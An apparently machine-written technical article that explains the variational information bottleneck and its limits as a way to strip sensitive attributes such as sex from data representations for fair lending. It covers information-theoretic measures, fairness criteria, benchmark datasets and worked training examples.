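# The variational information bottleneck as a way to remove sensitive information from representations, and its limits for fairness

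## Representations, information and fairness: the concepts needed

The variational information bottleneck (VIB) trains a neural network to turn each input into a short, noisy code. Training rewards the network for keeping information that helps predict a chosen label and penalises it for keeping any other information. Fairness researchers took an interest because that other information may include a person's sex, race or age. If the code does not contain such an attribute, decisions based only on the code cannot depend on it. The method belongs to the wider field of fair representation learning, which takes its measures from information theory and its goals from statistical definitions of discrimination.

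Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers' education, occupation, marital status, working hours and sex, and of whether each borrower repaid. It wants outside firms to build lending models from these records without discriminating by sex, but it cannot inspect every model. Deleting the sex column achieves little, because models can use other columns as proxies for it. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ZIP codes, which correlate with ethnicity in the United States. So the bank runs every record through an encoder, a network that replaces the record with a list of numbers, and releases only those numbers. In the usual notation, the record is the input X, repayment is the label Y, sex is the sensitive attribute S, and the list of numbers is the representation Z.

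This arrangement goes back to Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. Earlier work had proposed that an impartial party encode the data and vendors then build classifiers on the result. Zemel, Wu and colleagues had a computer learn the encoding from examples. The promise is that if Z carries nothing about S, no later user can treat the groups differently on the basis of Z, whatever model they train and whatever they intend. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, still state the aim that the data producer takes responsibility for fairness so that any data consumer can use the representation safely. Cerrato and colleagues regard this separation of duties as the approach's only unique advantage. For a single classifier, simpler methods that adjust its outputs are provably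 optimal if the user may consult S at decision time.

Zemel and colleagues' encoder gave each person a probability of belonging to each of a few "prototypes", typical points in the space of records. Training minimised a weighted sum of three quantities: the difference between the groups in average probability for each prototype, the error in rebuilding the record from the prototypes, and the error in predicting the label. On US survey data, the average probabilities for men and women differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype. The researchers also used the codes to predict age, which the encoder had not been trained to do. Accuracy was less than 7 percent lower than with a linear model on the raw records, and the difference between the sexes in the predictions was more than 97 percent smaller.

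However, equal averages are not enough to keep the promise. For example, every man could have probability 0.5 for some prototype, while half the women have 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The averages are equal, but a rule that approves anyone between 0.4 and 0.6 approves all the men and none of the women. Zemel and colleagues note that their proof that equal averages lead to equal treatment holds for classifiers that combine the probabilities linearly. A guarantee that covers every classifier requires Z and S to be statistically independent, and information theory provides a measure of how far they are from independence.

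### Measuring information

The entropy of a variable A, H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), measures the uncertainty about A in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a data column with two-thirds men and one-third women has about 0.92 bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains when B is known.

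Mutual information is the difference between the two: I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B). It is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent. Suppose half the bank's borrowers are women and Z is a single binary digit that matches sex for 75 percent of the men and 75 percent of the women. Knowing Z then reduces the uncertainty about sex from 1 bit to 0.811, so I(Z;S), the leakage, is 0.189 bits. Small figures in bits need some caution, because if the digit matches only 60 percent of the time, the leakage falls to 0.029 bits, but Z still allows a person's sex to be guessed correctly three times in five.

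Conditional mutual information measures how much B reduces uncertainty about A when a third variable C is already known: I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C). It can be larger or smaller than I(A;B). Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, point to the "exclusive or" relation. Let Z and S be two independent fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Z alone is useless for predicting Y, so I(Y;Z) = 0, but Z determines Y once S is known, so I(Y;Z|S) = 1 bit. Conversely, if Z is a copy of S, then I(Y;Z|S) = 0 however well S predicts Y.

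The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes and is defined as KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)]. It is zero only when the two are identical, and it depends on their order. From p = (0.75, 0.25) to q = (0.5, 0.5) the divergence is 0.189 bits, while from q to p it is 0.208 bits. The first figure equals the leakage above because the mutual information I(Z;S) is the average KL divergence between the distribution of Z within each group and the distribution of Z over everyone. Replacing S with X gives I(Z;X) = average over x of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)), which is the starting point for the variational form of the bottleneck.

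Under the data processing inequality, if C depends on A only through B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). In the bank's case, sex is related to the record, the encoder computes Z from the record, and a firm computes its decision Ŷ from Z, so I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S). If the firm flips a random tenth of the binary digits in the example, the share that match sex drops from 75 to 70 percent, and the information about sex drops from 0.189 to 0.119 bits. No processing of the digits can raise that information above 0.189 bits.

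If Z leaks no information about sex, the data processing inequality guarantees that a decision computed from Z alone is independent of sex. If Z leaks a little, the inequality limits how much information about sex the decision can carry, but, as Gupta and colleagues observe, it does not by itself limit how far approval rates may differ between men and women. The guarantee also covers only what a firm computes from Z, so it no longer holds if the firm joins the codes to names or addresses from elsewhere.

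### Sufficiency, minimality and the bottleneck

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a representation sufficient when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that encoding loses no information about the label. It is minimal when it has the smallest I(Z;X) of all sufficient representations. For example, suppose a loan record consists of two independent, fair binary digits, one for whether the borrower repays, which is the label, and one for which of two clerks typed the form. A code that copies both digits is sufficient and holds 2 bits about the record. A code that copies only the repayment digit is also sufficient but holds 1 bit, so it is minimal. A code that copies only the clerk's digit is not sufficient, because it holds no information about repayment.

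Real records do not split so cleanly. Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, as *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes, and this is the difficulty that the information bottleneck addresses. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, began from speech: a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave and still keeps all the words. Classical compression theory needs somebody to specify in advance which distortions of the signal matter, and for speech nobody can do this well. Their solution was to let a second variable, here Y, determine what is relevant. The encoder should minimise

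I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y),

where β sets the price of losing label information. At β = 0 every input goes to a single code. As β grows without limit, the code becomes arbitrarily detailed.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp[−β KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z))].

An input x is likely to receive a code z when the label probabilities for that code are close to the label probabilities for x. Two borrowers with the same chance of repaying therefore have the same probabilities of receiving each code, however different their records look. The KL divergence in the exponent follows from the derivation and is not an assumption. The equation is circular because p(z) and p(y|z) depend on the encoder, so Tishby and colleagues solve it by updating the encoder and these two distributions in turn. This requires the joint distribution of X and Y, which is rarely known for records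 with dozens of columns. The variational version replaces both information terms with bounds that can be optimised by training a neural network on samples.

Achille and Soatto write the same trade-off as a loss with β on the other term:

H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X).

Since H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Z;Y) and the data fix H(Y), the only real change from the 1999 formula is the position of β. A value of 10 in that formula corresponds to 0.1 here. From here on, a larger β means stronger compression.

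Neither formula includes S. Zemel and colleagues noted that their method is related to the bottleneck but differs in what it removes. The bottleneck reduces information about the whole of X, whereas their method reduces information about one part of it, S, and tries to preserve the rest. Cerrato and colleagues express the fairness problem as minimising I(Z;S) while keeping I(Z;Y) above a chosen minimum.

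### Nuisances and sensitive attributes

Whether the bottleneck can serve as a fairness method depends on how the sensitive attribute S relates to the label Y. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as anything that affects the input but is independent of the label, so its mutual information with Y is zero. One example is the identity of the clerk who typed a form. Compression can discard a nuisance without making predictions worse, even if nobody has identified it beforehand.

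Sensitive attributes are seldom independent of the label. In Adult, a set of US survey records in which the label is an income above $50,000, *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that 11.2 percent of women are high earners. Given the overall rate of about 25 percent, the share among men must be about 31 percent, and I(Y;S) is roughly 0.04 bits. Even this small amount creates a conflict, because some of what predicts income also predicts sex. Gupta and colleagues argue that whenever I(Y;S) is positive, raising I(Z;Y) works directly against lowering I(Z;S).

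The literature uses the word "nuisance" loosely. Cerrato and colleagues at one point call S itself a "nuisance factor", which can mislead a reader who then applies a theorem about nuisances to S. Whether an attribute is a nuisance depends on its relation to a particular label in a particular dataset. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, fitted a graph of statistical dependences to a Portuguese bank's marketing records and found that age had no effect on whether a client took out a deposit. Cerrato and colleagues, however, describe the same dataset as showing disparate outcomes for clients under 25 and over 65. How the analyst divides a variable such as age may be enough to change whether it appears related to the label.

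### Three criteria on one table

Le Quy and colleagues count more than 20 measures of fairness in computer science alone. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) divide most of them into statistical definitions, which compare averages between groups, and individual definitions, which require similar people to receive similar treatment. Work on fair representations mostly uses statistical definitions. The invented counts below, for a lender's decisions on 100 men and 100 women, are enough to define three of these.

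| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Women | 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 |

The base rate, the share whose true label is positive, is 50 percent for men and 20 percent for women.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. The demographic parity gap is |P(Ŷ=1|S=1) − P(Ŷ=1|S=0)|. The lender approves 60 men and 20 women, a gap of 40 percentage points. The usual criticism of this measure is that it doesn't use the true labels, so a lender could close the gap by approving women at random. A similar rule of thumb in American employment practice is that the ratio of the groups' selection rates should be at least 80 percent. Here the ratio is 33 percent. Independence of Z and S directly guarantees demographic parity, because a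 decision computed from Z then has the same distribution in both groups.

Equalized odds makes the comparison separately among people with the same true label. Of those who would repay, the lender approves 90 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women, so the true positive rates differ by 30 points. Of those who would default, it approves 30 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women, so the false positive rates differ by 20. The equalized odds gap is the larger difference, 30 points. (Le Quy and colleagues add the two, which would give 50, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.)

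Calibration by group requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group: P(Y=1|score, S=1) = P(Y=1|score, S=0) for every value of the score. The lender's decision can be treated as a score with two values. Among approved applicants, 75 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women would repay. Among refused applicants, 12.5 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women would repay. Calibration fails because the repayment rates of men and women differ within each decision.

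Chouldechova and Roth report that, outside trivial cases, no classifier can give every group the same two error rates and the same repayment rate among approved applicants. They also point out that a lender cannot complete such a table in practice, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### The recurring datasets

Experiments in this field repeatedly use the same few public datasets. Adult comes from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, according to *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021). The task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, and the sensitive attribute is usually sex. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 who were scored by the risk-assessment software of the same name. The label is rearrest within two years, and the sensitive attribute is race. Rearrest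 is an imperfect measure of reoffending because, as Chouldechova and Roth point out, police arrest more people in the places they patrol more heavily. German credit classifies 1,000 bank customers from the 1970s as good or bad risks, with sex or age as the sensitive attribute.

Heritage Health comes from a 2011 competition to predict hospital stays, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives its size as about 150,000 patients. The sensitive attribute is normally age, but papers differ in how they group ages and what they predict. Zemel and colleagues predicted whether a patient would spend any days in hospital that year and split patients at 65. Gupta and colleagues predicted the Charlson index, a measure of serious illness linked to survival, and used nine age groups. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) predicted only whether the index was above zero and split patients at 70. Scores on "Health"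 from different papers may therefore be for different tasks.

An accuracy figure means little unless we know the score a model would get by always giving the more common answer. The table gives this baseline for the label. It also gives the share of the larger group, which is the baseline for attempts to recover the attribute from a code. The figures follow from counts in Le Quy and colleagues, except those for Heritage Health, which follow from *Be Intentional About Fairness!*.

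| Dataset | Label | Always giving the commoner label | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 75.2% | Men, 67% |
| COMPAS | Rearrest within two years | 54.5% | Black defendants, 51% |
| German credit | Good or bad risk | 70.0% | Men, 69% |
| Heritage Health | Any days in hospital | Above 80% | Aged 60 or under, 60% |

There is little room for improvement over these baselines. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, logistic regression with no fairness constraint reaches 84.4 percent accuracy on Adult and 73.7 percent on German credit. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gets 69.4 percent on German credit, slightly worse than predicting that every customer is a good risk. A fair representation that allows 76 percent accuracy on Adult has therefore lost nearly all the predictive value in the data, and an attacker who recovers sex from it with 67 percent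 accuracy does no better than by always guessing "man".

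## How the variational information bottleneck is built and trained

The bottleneck loss H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X) involves two distributions that nobody can calculate for a deep network. One is p(z), which gives how often each code occurs across all inputs. The other is p(y|z), which gives the chance of each label among the inputs that could have produced a particular code. Both require an integral over every possible input:

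p(z) = ∫ p(z|x) p(x) dx

p(y|z) = ∫ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) dx / p(z).

The bank knows p(z|x), since this is its own encoder, but it has only a sample of borrowers and one outcome for each. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, name two cases in which the calculation is feasible: when all three variables are discrete, and when they are jointly Gaussian. Neither covers a neural network that reads loan records. General-purpose estimators of mutual information have many limitations when the variables have many dimensions (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020, *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*).

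An ordinary network has no noise, so it gives each input one exact list of real numbers. Because a real number has unlimited digits, a single number could in principle hold a whole loan record. Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini (2023) note in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* that I(Z;X) is nominally infinite in this case. The encoder therefore has to be random. For each record, it outputs a probability distribution, and the code is a draw from that distribution.

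### Two bounds and a loss

Alemi and colleagues replaced each unknown distribution with an approximation whose error always has the same sign. For p(y|z) they used a second network, the decoder q(y|z), which takes a code and outputs a probability for each label. A KL divergence is never negative, so

average of −log q(y|z) = H(Y|Z) + average of KL(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)) ≥ H(Y|Z).

The left side is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Suppose 80 percent of the borrowers with a certain code repay, but the decoder gives them a 70 percent chance. The true uncertainty about repayment is 0.722 bits, and the cross-entropy is 0.759 bits. Replacing H(Y|Z) with the cross-entropy in I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) gives a lower bound on the label information I(Z;Y). Here the bound is too low by 0.037 bits, and training the decoder closes the gap.

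For p(z), Alemi and colleagues used a fixed distribution r(z), the prior, which they chose before training. It was a standard normal distribution in every dimension. Putting r(z) in place of p(z) in the KL form of I(Z;X) gives

average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) = I(Z;X) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) ≥ I(Z;X).

The left side is the rate. The loss for N training records adds it to the cross-entropy:

J = (1/N) Σₙ { E[−log q(yₙ|z)] + β KL(p(z|xₙ) ‖ r(z)) },

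where the expectation is over the encoder's noise. J is never below the true bottleneck loss. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, show that the two are equal only if the decoder matches p(y|z) exactly and the prior matches p(z) exactly. The derivation assumes that the encoder sees the label only through the input, which holds for the bank because the encoder never reads the repayment column. Wieczorek and Roth (2020), in *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, found that the decoder term can still serve as a lower bound without this assumption.

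Like the original bottleneck, this loss does not include S, and Alemi and colleagues presented this as a strength. They compared their method with the variational fair autoencoder, an earlier model that requires the user to specify which part of the input to ignore. The VIB finds irrelevant parts automatically.

### One training step

Suppose the bank's code has a single dimension and β is 0.1. For one borrower who repaid, a training step runs as follows.

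1. The encoder reads the record and outputs a mean μ = 1 and a standard deviation σ = 0.5.
2. The program draws a noise value ε from a standard normal distribution, say 0.6, and computes the code z = μ + σε = 1.3.
3. The decoder converts the code into a probability of repayment. If its current rule is 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), the probability is 0.931 and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.931 = 0.0716 nats.
4. The program computes the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the prior. For two normal distributions this has an exact formula, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which here gives ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits.
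5. The loss is 0.0716 + 0.1 × 0.818 = 0.153 nats.
6. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each weight in the encoder and decoder, and the optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

The second step is the reparameterization trick, which Alemi and colleagues took from work on variational autoencoders. If the program drew z directly from the encoder's distribution, backpropagation would have no derivative of z with respect to μ and σ. The program instead computes z = μ + σε, where all the randomness is in ε, which does not depend on any weight. When ε is 0.6, z rises by 1 for each unit increase in μ and by 0.6 for each unit increase in σ, so backpropagation can continue into the encoder. One draw per record is enough for the gradient to be right on average. With more dimensions, the program draws a separate ε for each and adds up the KL terms.

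The value of β determines whether a training step favours prediction or compression. Raising μ would make the decoder more confident in the right answer, lowering the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.138 per unit of μ. It would also raise the KL term at a rate of μ, which is 1. At β = 0.1 the net slope is −0.038, so the step increases the mean slightly. At β = 0.2 the slope would be +0.062, and the step would move the mean back towards zero, where the borrower's code would look like everyone else's. The KL term also pushes σ up until it reaches 1, while the cross-entropy usually pushes σ down, because noise sometimes puts a borrower's code among those of people who defaulted.

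The noise limits how much information a code can carry. If the means vary between borrowers so that all the codes together follow the standard normal prior, one dimension carries −½ ln σ² nats, a formula that *λ-VAE* (2026) gives for variational autoencoders. This is zero at σ = 1, 1 bit at σ = 0.5, 3.3 bits at σ = 0.1 and 6.6 bits at σ = 0.01, so each halving of σ adds one bit. The limit applies only if the bank releases the noisy codes and not the means. Even then, a single dimension with σ = 0.5 can carry enough information to encode a binary attribute such as sex.

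### The first experiments

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a code of 256 dimensions, and the decoder was a logistic regression. At β = 0.001 the VIB misclassified 1.13 percent of the 10,000 test images, against 1.38 percent for an ordinary network of similar design. A rival technique that penalises overconfident predictions had a published error of 1.17 percent, but Alemi and colleagues got 1.36 percent when they ran it themselves. They claimed only that the VIB worked reasonably well on its own, not that it was the best method of its kind.

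The more lasting result was how β affected the network. When β was very small, σ shrank towards zero, so the network became almost deterministic and overfitted the training images. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the rate was roughly 10 to 100 bits per image. Above about 0.01 the error rose steeply. Alemi and colleagues explain that the code then carried less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too little to distinguish ten digits. But the threshold depends on the network's design, since a version with a two-dimensional code still classified well at β = 0.1.

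"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" also tests the method on ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using features from a pretrained network. With β = 0.01, accuracy was 80.12 percent at a rate of about 45 bits per image. With β = 0, the rate was over 10,000 bits and accuracy fell to 78.87 percent. Compression therefore removed much of the information about each image without hurting prediction. But the experiments measured only accuracy and resistance to deliberately altered images, and did not test whether anyone could recover a particular attribute from the codes.

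### Slack from the prior

The rate exceeds I(Z;X) by KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)), the mismatch between the distribution of codes and the prior. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an exact identity, and the excess can be large. Suppose the encoder gives half the borrowers a mean of +2 and the other half a mean of −2, always with σ = 0.5. There are only two kinds of code, so Z carries at most 1 bit about the record. The rate is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits. About 2.3 bits of this are mismatch, because a standard normal prior puts most of its probability near zero, while the codes cluster around +2 and −2.

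The same caution applies to the MNIST figures. The training set has 60,000 images, so a code can hold at most log₂ 60,000 = 15.9 bits about which of them it came from. A rate of 100 bits over those images would therefore include at least 84 bits of mismatch. With an unlimited supply of new images, the code could hold more than 15.9 bits about its source image, but the rate would still be only an upper bound on that information.

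This error is safe for the bank because the rate never understates the leakage. By the data processing inequality, I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) ≤ rate, so a rate of 0.1 bits would guarantee that the code leaks at most 0.1 bits about sex. But a code that is useful for predicting repayment will usually need a higher rate, and once the rate exceeds 1 bit, the inequality no longer rules out that the code records sex completely.

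The mismatch also affects what the network learns. In the example, moving the two clusters closer together lowers the rate even when they remain far enough apart that no information is lost. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) describes this as an uncontrolled regularization on top of the bottleneck objective, and cites earlier evidence that such effects of the prior can dominate a model's performance. So when a VIB improves results, compression may not be the cause.

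One remedy is to fit the prior to the codes. Tavakoli and Bose use a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the codes in each training batch. In the two-cluster example, this would reduce the rate from 3.34 to 2.04 bits, which is still about twice the true information because one normal distribution cannot match two clusters. Since the fitted prior changes with each batch, Tavakoli and Bose treat the rate during training as only a surrogate, and freeze the prior before evaluation so that the upper bound holds again. A more flexible option is to learn the prior's shape with an invertible network. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) does this to remove what it calls an "excess-KL tax".

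### Collapse

A code that is the same for everyone has a rate of zero, and with strong enough compression it is the best solution. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, notes that every dataset has a maximum ratio of label information I(Z;Y) to total information I(Z;X). Call this ratio η. It follows that

H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X) ≥ H(Y) + (β − η) I(Z;X).

When β is greater than η, a code that carries any information has a higher loss than a constant code, whose loss is H(Y). The ratio is at most 1, and reaches 1 only when the input determines the label, so a constant code is always optimal when β is 1 or more. Noisy labels lower the threshold. In an example from Tavakoli and Bose, the label differs from a binary feature of the input 10 percent of the time, so the threshold is (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so the bank should expect a lower threshold.

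Networks often collapse at weaker compression than the theory predicts, as the MNIST experiment suggests. Tavakoli and Bose trained separate VIBs at eight compression strengths on four image datasets. Average accuracy was 57.3 percent, largely because the networks collapsed at the stronger settings. Their alternative, which reached 65.6 percent, first trains a network on the labels without compression and freezes it, then trains a small compressor and decoder on its output for each β. The best encoder uses only the label probabilities p(y|x) at every β, so the frozen network has to capture them only once. Most of the improvement came at strong compression, which a bank would want to use when trying to remove information.

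Related work finds the same behaviour in variational autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct the input from a noisy code. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) trained simplified linear models from 50 random starting points per setting. Once the weight on the KL term passed 1, training reliably ended at a code with no information, but adding another term to the loss kept the codes informative. Collapse can also affect only some dimensions of the code. A dimension whose σ reaches 1 for every input no longer carries information. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) addresses a related instability, where a small change in β makes the solution jump from an empty code to one that keeps nearly everything. Its method follows one solution through small changes in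 β and checks for signs of an approaching jump.

### When the input determines the label

It is natural to think of β as a dial that a user can turn to get any desired balance between compression and prediction. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that the dial does not work when the label is a deterministic function of the input. Label information can never exceed I(Z;X) or H(Y). For any β between 0 and 1, therefore,

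I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y).

A code that copies the label reaches this maximum whatever the value of β, so raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't change the best solution. At β = 1, a copy of the label, an empty code and every optimal compromise between them all score the same, so the objective provides no basis for choosing among them.

This result can apply to lending, even though two people with the same record can have different outcomes, because training uses a finite sample. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that in most classification datasets each input occurs at most once. If no two of the bank's borrowers have identical records, each record in the sample has exactly one outcome, so the label is a function of the input in the data used to compute the training loss. The result also holds approximately when the label is nearly deterministic.

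Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST with a two-dimensional code and a different estimate of I(Z;X). Across all values of β they found only three kinds of solution: no compression, with about 8 nats of information; ten tight clusters, one for each digit; and total collapse. The switch to collapse came at β ≈ 0.45 instead of 1, which they attributed to practical details of the optimisation. They then squared the compression term, making the objective I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)². This penalises each further bit more than the last, and each value of β then gives a single point on the trade-off. The network now produced ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

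The intermediate solutions were not especially meaningful. One of the three-cluster codes put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and the other eight digits together, and different runs grouped the digits differently. The objective depends only on the amount of information, so it cannot favour a sensible grouping over an arbitrary one with the same totals. A plot of accuracy against β from an ordinary VIB is also weak evidence about the real trade-off in the data, because where the theory predicts a single solution, differences between the plotted points come from the prior, the network's limits and the optimiser.

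### The conditional entropy bottleneck

Fischer's variant changes what the compression term measures. Since the code depends on the label only through the input, I(Z;X) is the sum of I(Z;Y) and I(Z;X|Y), the information about the input that remains once the label is known. The ordinary bottleneck rewards label information in one term and penalises it in the other. The conditional entropy bottleneck penalises only the remainder, and minimises

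I(Z;X|Y) − γ I(Z;Y).

With exact information terms this is the same problem as before, with γ = 1/β − 1, so that γ = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5. The approximation is different, because Fischer replaces the single prior for everybody with a trained network b(z|y), the backward encoder, that gives a separate distribution of codes for each label. If the two clusters in the earlier example were the borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted, b(z|y) could match both exactly, and the penalty would be zero instead of 3.34 bits. The variant also has a clear target, since a penalty of zero means that the code holds nothing about the input beyond the label, whereas the user cannot tell from a rate of, say, 5 bits how much of it is unnecessary.

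*Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* compares the two approaches on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes. The best accuracy was about 91.4 percent for a version of the conditional bottleneck and 90.7 percent for the VIB. The comparison is only suggestive, because each figure comes from a single training run and the two models used different types of code.

Zhang and colleagues keep both penalties, one with a common prior and one with a prior for each group of labels. They show that two encoders can have the same I(Z;X) but retain different amounts of information within each group, and that a single weight β cannot control these amounts. Their method improved results most clearly in classification with little training data.

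The conditional penalty could also help the bank limit what its codes reveal about sex, though none of this work was designed for that. Sex affects the code only through the record, so I(Z;S|Y) ≤ I(Z;X|Y). If the penalty fell to zero, a lending firm could learn nothing from the codes about a borrower's sex beyond what it could infer from repayment.

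## What compression alone removes and what it leaves

The VIB loss applies the same penalty to every bit that a code holds about a record, whether the bit concerns the borrower's sex or the clerk who typed the form. Keeping a bit lowers the loss only if it improves the prediction of the label enough to outweigh the penalty. Compression should therefore remove anything unrelated to the label, and Achille and Soatto proved that it does. But their proof does not cover attributes correlated with the label, as most sensitive attributes are.

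### Attributes unrelated to the label

Proposition 3.1 of Achille and Soatto concerns a nuisance n, which is independent of Y and can affect the code only through the record. If Z is sufficient, then

I(Z;n) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The right side is the amount by which the code's information about the record exceeds the record's information about the label. The proof has four steps.

1. Y and n are related to Z only through X, so the data processing inequality gives I(Z;Y,n) ≤ I(Z;X).
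2. Information about a pair is the information about one member plus the information about the other once the first is known: I(Z;Y,n) = I(Z;n) + I(Z;Y|n). Hence I(Z;n) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|n).
3. Because Y and n are independent, H(Y|n) = H(Y). Knowing n as well as Z cannot increase the average uncertainty about Y, so I(Z;Y|n) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,n) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y).
4. Sufficiency means that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Substituting this into the second step gives the result.

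A minimal sufficient code has the smallest surplus, so it has the lowest limit on how much it can reveal about any nuisance, including nuisances nobody has identified. In the earlier example of a record with a repayment digit and a clerk's digit, the surplus is 1 bit if the code copies both digits and zero if it copies only the repayment digit. Achille and Soatto conclude that minimising the bottleneck loss as β approaches zero produces a sufficient code that is invariant to nuisances.

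The fourth step requires the representation to be sufficient. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, state the same inequality for any representation, but it doesn't hold for all of them. A code that copies only the clerk's digit violates it, because the code contains 1 bit of information about the clerk while the right side of the inequality is 1 − 1 = 0.

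The surplus does not always consist of information about nuisances. Achille and Soatto show that X can always be written as a function of Y and some nuisance n. For that nuisance, the first step becomes an equality, and

I(Z;n) = I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) − ε, where ε = I(Z;Y|n) − I(X;Y).

The residual ε lies between 0 and H(Y|X), so it is zero when the record determines the label. When the label is noisy, the residual can account for the whole surplus. Suppose half the borrowers repay, the record is a single binary digit that matches repayment 90 percent of the time, and n marks the records where it does not. A code that copies the digit contains 1 bit of information about the record, and the record contains 0.531 bits about repayment, so the surplus is 0.469 bits. The digit is 0 or 1 equally often whether or not it matches, so the code contains no information about n and all 0.469 bits are residual.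 Achille and Soatto argue that H(Y|X) is usually zero or much smaller than I(Z;X), which is reasonable for clear photographs but less so for loans. The upper bound on I(Z;n) holds in either case.

### Tests with nuisances

Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, tested the idea on photographs in ten classes, each partly covered by a handwritten digit. They trained a network to classify the photographs using a relative of the VIB that multiplies the network's activations by noise, then trained a second network to read the digit from the first network's code. As β rose, the second network made more mistakes about the digit. Over the same range, the first network classified the photographs better because it overfitted less.

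Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Drop-Bottleneck* with an ordinary VIB and codes of 32, 64 and 128 dimensions. Raising β to about 0.1 divided by the number of dimensions hardly changed the error on the photographs, but it raised the error on the digits to about 90 percent, the rate for random guessing among ten digits. Above that value of β, the error on the photographs rose too.

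The result depended on the noise. When Kim and colleagues replaced each random code with the most likely value of its distribution, the second network recovered much of the information about the digits. Raising β to hide the digits in these noiseless codes damaged the classification of the photographs before the digits were hidden. A bank that releases the encoder's means because they are more stable than random codes could therefore undo much of the removal.

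In *Variational Leakage*, Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues (2021) directly measured how leakage changed with β, focusing on attributes that a system's designer does not know an attacker wants. Their training combined the VIB loss with further steps that pushed the overall distribution of codes towards the prior, and never used S. The attacker knew the encoder and trained a classifier on a set of codes labelled with S. Atashin and colleagues also estimated I(Z;S) with a separate neural network. In one experiment, they coloured 70,000 handwritten digits red, green or blue, independently of the digit. Increasing β reduced the leakage about colour without changing the accuracy of digit recognition from the codes, as expected from the proposition.

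### Attributes correlated with the label

A small example shows what changes when the attribute is related to the label. Let the attribute S be 1 for men and 0 for women, with equal probability. Let the label Y, repayment, equal S with probability 0.75. The record X consists of Y, S and a string N of random bits that are independent of both. Putting the label in the record is artificial, but it keeps uncertainty about repayment from complicating the result.

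The minimal sufficient code is Z = Y. It holds 1 bit about the record, all of it about the label, so the surplus is zero and the code contains no information about N. The proposition does not apply to sex. Z matches sex for 75 percent of borrowers, so the leakage is 0.189 bits. A firm that approves everyone with Z = 1 approves 75 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women. The demographic parity gap is 0.5, even though every person the firm approves repays and every person it refuses would have defaulted.

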